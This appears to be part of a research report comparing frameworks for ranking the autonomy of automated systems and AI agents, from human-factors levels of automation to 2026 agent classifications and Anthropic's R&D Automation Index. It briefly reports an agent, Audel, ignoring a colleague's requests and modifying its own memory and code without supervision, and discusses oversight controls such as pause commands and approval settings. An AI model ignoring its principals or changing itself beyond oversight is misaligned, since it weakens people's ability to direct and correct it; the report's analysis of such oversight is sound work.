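| System | Starts without a new request? | Uses results of earlier runs? | Chooses when and why to run next? |
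|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program that a clerk starts | No | Perhaps running totals | No |
| Payroll program on a monthly timer | Yes | Perhaps running totals | No |
| Routine without a memory store | Yes | Only through changes it made to the project | No |
| Inbox system with memory and its own timers | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Headlong | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |

Even the last column is a matter of degree. A simple program that retries a failed download after ten minutes also sets its own timer, but only for the one reason a programmer wrote in advance. An inbox system can set a timer based on something nobody listed, such as the fact that a colleague usually answers after lunch.

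Ending the current run is not enough to stop a system that schedules itself. Stored timers survive a restart and will wake the agent again, so the owner must also cancel them and close the inbox to new events. Headlong has one command that pauses a single agent and another, which its documentation calls a panic button, that stops every Headlong process on the machine.

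## Can autonomy be ranked on a single scale?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argued over this question for decades before language models could use tools. They mostly wrote about "levels of automation", but their scales rank much the same thing as autonomy. Their work supports ranking a single decision by how much of it the machine takes over, but gives much less support to ranking whole systems, because one system can do more than another in some respects and less in others.

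### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered how an operator could share control of a remote vehicle with a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, they proposed levels to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. Their original table filled three pages, and most people know it in a condensed form:

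| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
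| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The computer first carries out decisions at level 5, where it still needs a person's approval, and stops needing approval at level 6. A suggestion tool can therefore reach level 5, because its proposals take effect only if a person adopts them. For example, an email tool at level 5 sends its draft when the user presses "send".

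A coding agent that asks for approval before every command is at level 5, the same as the email tool, even though the agent chooses a whole series of steps. The scale doesn't capture this difference because it rates one decision at a time. It also leaves out who set the goal and how long the system has been running.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern the number of options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the human finds out. These three things can vary independently. For example, a level 6 system might list every option it considered before its veto period begins, while a level 5 system shows only the one it recommends. The level 6 system ranks higher, although its user may be better informed.

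Even a simple machine can be at several levels at once. In an experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could record the steps for a robotic arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut and pulled, and if it sensed resistance, it went back and turned the nut again. The operator had chosen every step in advance, which is level 1, but the computer determined on its own whether the nut was off and acted on the result, which is level 7 or above.

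### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) assigned a separate level of automation to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. In a hospital, for example, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver a drug through an automated pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

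Two email systems show how this affects a ranking. Suppose 0 means that a person does the work alone, 1 that software helps a little, 2 that it proposes an action or acts with approval, and 3 that it acts by itself.

| Function | Email monitor | Reply tool |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3: reads every message on arrival | 1: reads a message the owner opens |
| Analysing it | 3: judges which messages are urgent | 1: summarises the message |
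| Selecting a decision | 0: the owner decides how to respond | 2: proposes a reply |
| Carrying it out | 0: the owner writes and sends the reply | 2: sends the reply once the owner approves |

Both systems total 6. If the last two functions count double, the reply tool scores higher, 10 to 6. If the first two count double, the monitor scores higher, 12 to 8. Neither weighting is correct in general, because an owner worried about privacy has reason to care more about what the software reads, while one worried about embarrassing messages has reason to care more about what it sends. Even the unweighted totals are questionable, since the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3.

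Some comparisons need no weights. If system A has scores *a*₁ to *a*₄ and system B has scores *b*₁ to *b*₄, A clearly ranks higher when

*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every function *i*, and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one.

An inbox system that reads, judges, decides and replies by itself scores 3 on every function, so it outranks both the monitor and the reply tool. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order.

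### The levels of driving automation

The most familiar levels today are those for cars. The engineering body SAE International defines six in its standard J3016, and the US road-safety regulator uses the same categories.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if the system cannot cope? | Under what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
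| 1 | The driver and the system, which does one of the two | The driver | The driver | Those stated for the system |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver | Those stated for the system |
| 3 | The system | The system | The driver, when the system asks | Those stated for the system |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system | Those stated for the system |
| 5 | The system | The system | The system | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

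SAE calls the stated conditions the operational design domain. A manufacturer might limit a system to motorways, dry weather or speeds below 60 km/h. The levels are based on who is responsible for what, so they are a poor guide to how capable a car is. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace outranks a Level 2 system that can steer on most motorways, even though the motorway system may do the harder driving.

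The steps between levels are also unequal. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the system a second control to operate, while moving from Level 2 to Level 3 lets the driver look away from the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, concluded that being able to look away makes highly automated driving markedly different from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead but still needs the driver to watch the road. When drivers did other tasks, their awareness of the situation deteriorated with either system.

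A driver given the job of watching may not do it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, but some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

Several parts of J3016 carry over to software agents. A coding agent that a developer has to watch resembles Level 2. One that works alone and calls the developer when it gets stuck resembles Level 3, and one that can always bring its work to a safe stop by itself resembles Level 4. The stated conditions are probably the most useful part. A team could let an agent merge small updates without approval during working hours in projects with thorough tests, and require approval for everything else. The agent would then operate at different levels for different changes.

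Taking over is usually easier with software than in a car. A driver may have only seconds to respond, whereas an agent can often save its work and wait until morning. Taking over is harder when an agent gets stuck after sending half a batch of emails or moving half a database. The person who takes over at that point may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

The J3016 levels of driving automation don't help establish who decides a system's goals. Driving is a single, well-understood task, and J3016 treats choosing the destination as separate from it. A software agent's tasks vary widely, and a continuously operating system may choose its next task itself.

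### What happens when automation fails

A ranking would be more useful if it predicted outcomes. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested whether more automation helps people while it works and hurts them when it fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control or running an industrial process. Within each experiment they ranked the systems, counting a higher level or a later function as more automation, all else being equal. They thought it impossible to rank a system that does more of an early function against one that does less of a later function, which is the problem in comparing the email monitor with the reply tool. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

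For each outcome, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher outcome, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

| Outcome | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 | 9 |
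| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 | 12 |

The results support the lumberjack effect, although the evidence on workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Tau measures how consistent an effect is but not how large, so a designer cannot use the table to estimate how much a given step would reduce performance. Onnasch and colleagues used rankings because few of the experiments had reported effect sizes.

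Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation that brought benefits without added risk, since each increase seemed to bring more risk when the automation failed. The results also cast doubt on using intermediate levels to keep operators involved and so avoid the problems of full automation, an approach Endsley and Kaber (1999) discussed in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

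The effect was strongest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people understand a situation better when they have to choose the actions themselves.

This boundary comes before the one between suggestion and action, because a tool that recommends one course of action has already made a selection, even if a person carries it out. If the finding applies to software, a developer who habitually accepts a suggestion tool's fixes may already be less prepared to write their own when the tool is wrong. Moving to agents would then add to an existing problem.

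However, the figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the other four report no results for taking over after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the boundary only after calculating their main results. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis that still needs a proper test.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the results may not apply to experts, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students. They looked separately at the other four and added their own unpublished experiment, in which licensed operators ran a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Automation improved routine performance in one of these five experiments, made it worse in one and had no clear effect in three. The nuclear operators understood the situation better with more automation, the opposite of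 the average result.

These five experiments give good reason not to assume that a higher level helps experts in their routine work. They provide hardly any evidence about failures, because only one, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over. It found no effect. Both novices and experts use AI agents, so neither group of experiments settles what will happen to these users.

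### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy in 2012, after the military had paid for many studies of them. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* argues that levels focus attention on the computer and neglect how well people and computers work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle operates at one level for an entire mission, but it performs many functions at once, and people may control some and delegate others. A drone might fly between set points by itself while a person operates its camera, and the division may change for landing.

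The Defense Science Board also complained that military planners had turned levels of autonomy into a development plan, in which each new system should reach a higher level than the last. Automating more functions does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. The Board reports that demand for drone surveillance had outgrown what the systems were designed for, and that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people to support it.

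The Board instead proposed that designers ask which people in the chain of command each design's automation supports, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the system gives up for each improvement. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may adapt badly to a surprise. This approach is more informative than a level, but it doesn't produce a ranking, and the Board offered it only as a starting point. The Board objected to giving a whole system one fixed level, but it also described autonomy as a continuum, so it accepted that people can delegate more or less.

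Several airlines reached a similar conclusion from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on how these airlines had defined strict levels of automation for their pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. The combinations did not form a simple hierarchy, so the airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose whichever one suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

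*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that "autonomy" combines at least two different properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, while self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than NASA let them. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

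The same distinction applies to measurements of AI agents. METR's task horizon is closer to a measure of self-sufficiency, because it estimates which tasks a model can complete. The length of a turn in Claude Code and the share of actions users approve automatically are closer to measures of self-directedness. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is a claim of under-reliance, which a single autonomy score would hide. A capable agent under close supervision could get the same score as a weak agent that nobody watches, even though the weak agent needs more supervision and the capable one may need less.

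Two scores would not be enough either, because self-sufficiency depends on the task and the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a home thermostat works well by itself but would not work outdoors in Antarctica. They also argue that a highly capable machine with a lot of freedom can still cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

### The 2018 exchange

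In 2018 a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* addressed the dispute over levels of automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* explains that manufacturers were moving faster than research on how people interact with automation. The issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, who had studied these levels since the 1990s.

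Kaber criticised levels but wanted to improve them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to him in the same issue, he acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. He also wrote that descriptions of levels mean little for design if nobody can connect them to how people perform. But he considered levels handy and thought researchers should not discard them without a replacement. Kaber (2019) summarises his proposal in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. He suggests that researchers describe how people respond to each level and use the results to build more detailed frameworks, for example by adding detail to the SAE levels.

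Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They suspect that the concept itself is faulty because its predictions have been unreliable for decades, and they don't think the lack of a replacement is a reason to keep it. Finer levels would also need far more data on human performance, which they don't expect anyone to collect. They add that SAE's levels simplify a great deal, since the 2016 edition left out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which can both intervene in driving.

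Defenders of levels have a good answer to some of this criticism. Sheridan explains in his book that he and Verplank never meant the 1978 scale to guide designers, which critics had complained it failed to do. The Defense Science Board largely agreed, blaming the people who had turned his descriptions into a development plan.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels more directly in her 2018 reply to Kaber, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level as one of several choices that designers make for each function, along with when to use the automation. The level for a task can also change as needs change, which answers the objection that a vehicle does different things at different points in a mission.

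But it meets that objection by giving up the single scale. If each function has its own level and the levels can change, describing the whole system requires a table of levels that may need updating every hour. Endsley and the Defense Science Board disagree more about the word "level" than about how to describe a system.

The criticism that levels predict human performance poorly is harder to answer. Onnasch and colleagues provide some evidence that levels predict it, at least for students in laboratories, but Jamieson and Skraaning are right that this is a weak basis for designing a power plant. A scale can still be useful without predicting performance. Drivers can use the SAE levels to know whether they have to watch the road, and a team can use Sheridan and Verplank's levels to specify whether an agent must wait for approval or only report afterwards. Both scales work best when applied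 to one function under stated conditions.

Whole systems, and the three kinds of AI system, can still form a partial order. A continuously operating system that manages an inbox and sends replies outranks a tool that only drafts them, because it does more of every function and runs for longer without anyone's involvement. But a dot doing proactive research does not outrank a coding agent fixing a security flaw, because although the dot chooses what to look into and can start without a request, the coding agent can change the project's code.

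## Do current classifications of AI agents agree?

Current classifications mostly agree about the extremes but disagree about the systems in between, because they rate different things. One ranks what the user does, another what the AI does, and a third how much control a model has over the program around it. A fourth gives each system four separate ratings, and a fifth rates jobs instead of systems. The same coding agent can therefore correctly rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

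The word "agent" has a similar problem, which Lassiter and Bent trace to the 1970s. They contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which the model must direct the process. A workflow that prepares a report every Friday could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to send a prompt because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

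Lassiter and Bent prefer to measure "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics that people associate with agents. They organise their September 2026 survey around five dimensions:

- *Environmental interaction* is how well a system understands its surroundings and can affect them.
- *Learning and adaptation* is its ability to improve and change its behaviour.
- *Autonomy* is its capacity to operate without external guidance.
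- *Goal-directed behaviour* is its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.
- *Temporal coherence* is its ability to stay consistent in memory, context and intent.

Many of the measures they collect concern skill. The Tool Dexterity Index, for instance, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −0.5 for overlooking a better one and −1 for misusing one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If an agent had ten opportunities and used the best tool seven times, overlooked a better one twice and misused one once, it would score (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The score does not depend on whether a person approved every call or nobody was watching.

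### What each scheme measures

Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

- *Operator (level 1).* The user plans the work, and the agent helps by suggesting search terms or completing code. It may propose actions but cannot take them without approval.
- *Collaborator (level 2).* The user and the agent plan together and work in parallel. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
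- *Consultant (level 3).* The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- *Approver (level 4).* The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or approval for a consequential action.
- *Observer (level 5).* The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot give it any input.

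Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, use the role of the AI instead. They wrote about progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Some of their labels are the same as those of Feng and colleagues but mean something different:

| Level | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
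| 1 | Operator | Tool: handles minor subtasks while a person controls the task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal |
| 4 | Approver | Expert: leads the work, with guidance and feedback from a person |
| 5 | Observer | Agent: works fully autonomously |

The two schemes use "consultant" differently. In one, it is an AI that waits for a person to ask it something, and in the other, it is a user who waits for the AI to ask. They also differ on "agent", which one scheme reserves for its top level and the other applies to all five levels.

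Morris and colleagues expect better models to make higher levels of autonomy possible. Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design decision, object that capable models are useful at every level. Morris and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that people may prefer a low level for some tasks, including for safety.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program, meaning which instructions the computer runs and in what order. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argues against building systems of the highest kind. An email program could be at any of their five levels:

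1. A *simple processor* shows the user a summary that the model wrote, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. A *router* lets the model choose between two paths, such as marking a message urgent or leaving it.
3. A *tool caller* lets the model choose which function to run and with what inputs, such as searching the calendar for Thursday.
4. A *multi-step agent* lets the model decide whether to continue and what to do next.
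5. A *fully autonomous agent* lets the model write new code and run it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile instead of a single level. They rate its autonomy (how far it acts without external direction or control), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and goal complexity. They don't combine these ratings into a total, which would require weighing properties such as generality and autonomy against each other.

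The fifth scheme comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at AI companies, such as catching problems during a training run, and rated how far current AI automates each one:

| Level | How far AI automates the task |
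|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up |
| 2 | AI assists, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI collaborates by doing large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts |
| 4 | AI leads by doing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output |
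| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. A single agent could be at AL4 for fixing bugs and AL2 for choosing experiments.

### Five arrangements on five scales

The next table applies the schemes to code completion, a coding agent that asks before every action, the same agent with full auto-approval, a dot with approval rules, and an agent running on Headlong. The placements are this report's own, based on each scheme's wording and how these systems work.

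| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 1, operator | 1, tool | Simple processor | Low autonomy, GC.1 | AL2 |
| Coding agent that asks before every action | 1 for acting, 3 for planning | 3, collaborator | Multi-step agent | Low autonomy, GC.4 | AL3 |
| Same agent with auto-approval | 4, approver | 4, expert | Fully autonomous agent | High autonomy, GC.4 | AL4 |
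| Dot with approval rules | 4, approver | 4, expert | Fully autonomous agent | Medium autonomy, GC.4 | AL4 |
| Headlong | Closest to 5, observer | 5, agent | Fully autonomous agent | High autonomy, GC.4 or above | AL5 for some tasks |

Code completion is the easiest to classify. It is a suggestion tool, so its user counts as an operator and the software as a simple processor. It reaches AL2 because it can speed up programming considerably while the programmer stays in control. A tool that writes whole functions on request would be closer to level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, since it does more than minor subtasks.

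The coding agent that asks before every action is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues write that even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which points to level 1. But at level 1 the user also does the long-term planning, and here the agent works out how to fix the bug, as it would at level 3. Level 4 doesn't fit, even though the user at that level is called an "approver", because a level 4 agent rarely needs its user.

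Mitchell and colleagues' scheme ranks the same agent much higher, because the model chooses each next step and decides when to stop. The agent also writes code, but it needs a person's approval to run it. If writing code is enough for the top level, the agent belongs there. The table lists it one level lower, on the more cautious reading that the agent must also be able to run the code without approval.

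Turning on auto-approval changes neither the model nor the tools. In the table, it moves the agent from level 1 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale with respect to acting, but up only one level on the Morris, Mitchell and Epoch AI scales. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, only autonomy changes. If a person still reviews the finished work, the agent reaches AL4 rather than AL5.

The dot is close to Feng and colleagues' example of level 4, in which the user first specifies which actions need approval. OpenAI said in December 2026 that dots check with their users before important actions, and users must approve every purchase. The dot is not level 5 because a user can send it instructions and, as Engadget reported, open its computer to see what it is doing. Under Mitchell and colleagues' classification, it is a fully autonomous agent because it can write and run code on that computer.

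These placements apply to a dot with assigned work. During proactive research, which is read-only, the same dot would be a multi-step agent at most. Search Engine Journal reports that a user's custom rules cannot lift the read-only restriction.

Headlong doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' scheme well. The observer in their scheme can't give the agent input, but anyone with access can message a Headlong agent, and its owner can pause it. But a message may have little effect. In an exchange Laude published, Audel declined a colleague's request to pass on a message, then ignored the follow-up.

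A second difficulty is that Audel's repair of its own memory had no user as Feng and colleagues define the term, because nobody made the initial request. Their scheme is based on the user's role, so it cannot classify the repair. Epoch AI's wording is easier to apply because no human took part in the repair, which meets the description of level 5 for that task.

All five schemes put code completion at or near the bottom and Headlong at or near the top. But most rank an auto-approved coding agent and a dot equally, although the coding agent stops when its task is done and the dot stays in service for months. None uses running time to set a level. They also give little detail on who decides the goals, apart from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's GC.5, which includes systems that generate their own. Feng and colleagues and Epoch AI mostly rank systems by how people direct and check the work.

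The best scheme depends on the decision someone needs to make. A manager working out how much staff time an agent will take could start with Feng and colleagues' scheme. A security engineer may learn more from Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, because a model that can write and run its own code can do things that no programmer listed in advance, even if it requests approval first.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

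The largest published application of any of these schemes is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, which uses Epoch AI's levels to rate Anthropic's own research and development. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August, which corresponds to AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic produced the ratings:

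1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Anthropic seems to have made the top level harder to reach. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement", but AL5 in Anthropic's index means no human is in the loop. Mint describes an AL5 system as one that identifies a problem, determines what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a bug and never looks at the result, that could count as level 5 for Epoch AI, but it would not fit Mint's description because a person identified the problem. This stricter wording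 partly explains the absence of AL5 work at Anthropic.

It also doesn't conflict with what Audel did. Anthropic rated categories of work, and one unsupervised repair would not raise a category to AL5 if people usually took part in such repairs.

The rise from under 1% to 26% measures how much work crossed the boundary into AL4, which requires AI to complete most of a task. It doesn't measure how much AI's contribution grew. If agents did 45% of the work on each of 26 tasks in February and 55% in August, and the other 74 tasks in a sample of 100 stayed at AL3, the share of tasks at AL4 would rise from zero to 26%. AI's part in each of those 26 tasks would have grown by only ten percentage points. Agents could also improve a great deal within AL3 without changing the share at AL4.

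The result also depends on how much each category counts. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a category that occupied a hundred people would count the same as one that occupied one person. Weighting by working hours could give a very different figure. The task list also matters. If Anthropic rated February's work using the tasks it found in July, the comparison would leave out work that people had stopped doing by July.

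#### Can Claude grade its own work?

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much its models do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Using a separate Claude model as the grader only partly reduces this risk, since two similar models may misread a record in the same way.

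The error could go in either direction. Claude might overestimate AI's contribution if agents wrote many of the records and overstated what they had done. But in Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved when none was, and the same mistake here would make the work look less automated than it was. If the error was the same size in February and August, it would affect the trend less than the 26% figure.

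Human graders might not solve the problem, because the levels leave a lot to judgement. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". At AL3 a person makes the decisions, while at AL4 a person supervises and corrects. A researcher who redirects an agent twice in an afternoon could be doing either. To test the scale, several outsiders could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If they disagreed with one another about AL3 and AL4 as often as they disagreed with Claude, the main weakness would be the scale rather than the grader.

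Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR has since examined Anthropic's research from outside, interviewing staff and analysing internal data over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

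This makes it more plausible that Claude's part in the work has grown, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure. A laboratory could double its pace with agents that work under close direction at AL3. It could also have agents lead a quarter of its tasks and gain little, if people still limited the pace of the rest. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

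### Testing a level by adding help

An evaluator could also find out how much help an agent needs, instead of judging from records. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works without help while a user, either a person or another AI, stands by. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the user offers the kind of help typical of level 4 in the next round, then of level 3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The user records what they did, and these records determine the agent's level.

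Suppose an evaluator gives a coding agent 50 tasks and requires it to complete 80% of them, and the agent's harness never makes it wait for approval.

| Round | Help from the user | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 | 62% |
| 2 | Approving or rejecting actions, supplying passwords | 37 | 74% |
| 3 | Also answering questions and giving feedback | 42 | 84% |

The agent passes in the third round, so it is at level 3. If the required success rate were 70%, it would be at level 4, and if it were 60%, at level 5. With only 50 tasks, a result of 84% has a margin of error of about ten points, so another set of similar tasks could easily give a result below 80%.

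This kind of evaluation can take a lot of resources, since an agent at level 1 would have to go through all five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and giving more or less help from there.

The greater problem is that a higher level on the test can reflect more capability rather than more autonomy, and Feng and colleagues want to keep the two apart. If the developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent might complete 41 of the 50 tasks (82%) without help. It would then move from level 3 to level 5, even though it must still ask for permission at the same points and its user can still do the same things. An easier set of tasks would have the same effect, so a very simple tool could reach level 5 if the tasks were simple enough.

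The harness does affect the result in one way. An agent that must wait for approval before acting cannot finish anything in the first round, however capable it is. The measured level is therefore roughly

min(the level the harness allows, the highest level at which the agent is capable enough).

An agent at level 3 might have a restrictive harness, a weak model or both. To find out which, an evaluator could rerun the tasks with software that grants every request automatically. If success rises to 80%, the restriction was in the harness. If it stays at 62%, the agent needs help beyond having its requests granted.

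### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would use such tests to support autonomy certificates, digital documents stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company independent of the developer would issue them.

The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can edit a database.

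Developers could use certificates when they combine agents from different companies. If all the agents were at level 1, each would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many agents at level 2, to work better.

However, an assisted evaluation is poor evidence for a maximum level. The agent in the example needed level 3 help to reach 80%, but nothing stopped it from working alone in the first round, when it got 19 tasks wrong. A certifier would need to show that the agent stops and asks in the situations its level requires, preferably because the harness forces it to.

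A certificate could also become inaccurate within minutes of ordinary use, because a user can turn on auto-approval with one setting. The certificate would have to cover every available setting or require the developer to lock some of them. Headlong would be even harder to certify because its agents can change their own software. By late August, Laude had adopted more than 50 of Audel's code changes in the main version, and a strict renewal rule would have required a new check for many of them.

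A lower-level certificate would not always mean less danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a single simple approval first. The second agent has a lower level, but if the user readily approves, the risks are similar.

### Reading the code instead

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score an agent without running it. They score its orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools and to people. Their two main criteria are impact (what the agent can do and where) and oversight (how people can follow and control it).

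They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. An inspector can read that setting and see whether the agent's code runs on the developer's own machine or in a container that limits the damage. This takes little effort and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent to see what it does.

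Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but point out that it cannot capture how the user and agent interact. Two developers may run identical copies of Claude Code, one reading every request and the other approving everything automatically.

Headlong is a good test of how much inspection can reveal, because its code is public and unusually short. Laude puts the core at about 11,000 lines and says a person can read it from end to end. A reader would learn that the installer requires an explicit "yes" before it sets up an agent without a container, but not that Audel runs without one or which passwords its owners have given it.

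An inspector therefore also needs the particular installation's settings and access rights, and logs of what people approved. Those logs may show that a user clicked "approve" within a second, but not whether the user understood the request.

### Are any agents fully autonomous yet?

Lassiter and Bent say that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether that is true depends on which scale defines "fully autonomous".

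The statement is false by Mitchell and colleagues' wording, because their highest level covers a model that creates and runs new code, which a coding agent with auto-approval does routinely. One could defend the statement by also requiring that a fully autonomous system have no restrictions on what its code can do. That would exclude agents in containers, but it would make the level depend on permissions as well as program flow.

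The statement is true of the systems in the table by Feng and colleagues' wording, because users can still send each of them instructions. This barrier is weak, because a developer could create a level 5 agent without giving the model new abilities. The developer would only have to take an auto-approved coding agent and close the channel through which its user sends messages, keeping only the logs and an off-switch. Feng and colleagues think that level 5 might be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

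In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave autonomous personal assistants as an example of level 5, their top level, and considered them not yet possible. A dot is a personal assistant that works independently much of the time, but its approval rules keep it at level 4. Headlong has a better claim to level 5, at least if the level describes only how the AI works with people and not how well it performs.

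Ratings on Epoch AI's scale vary by task. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in any area it measured, while Audel's 48-minute repair qualifies as a single task.

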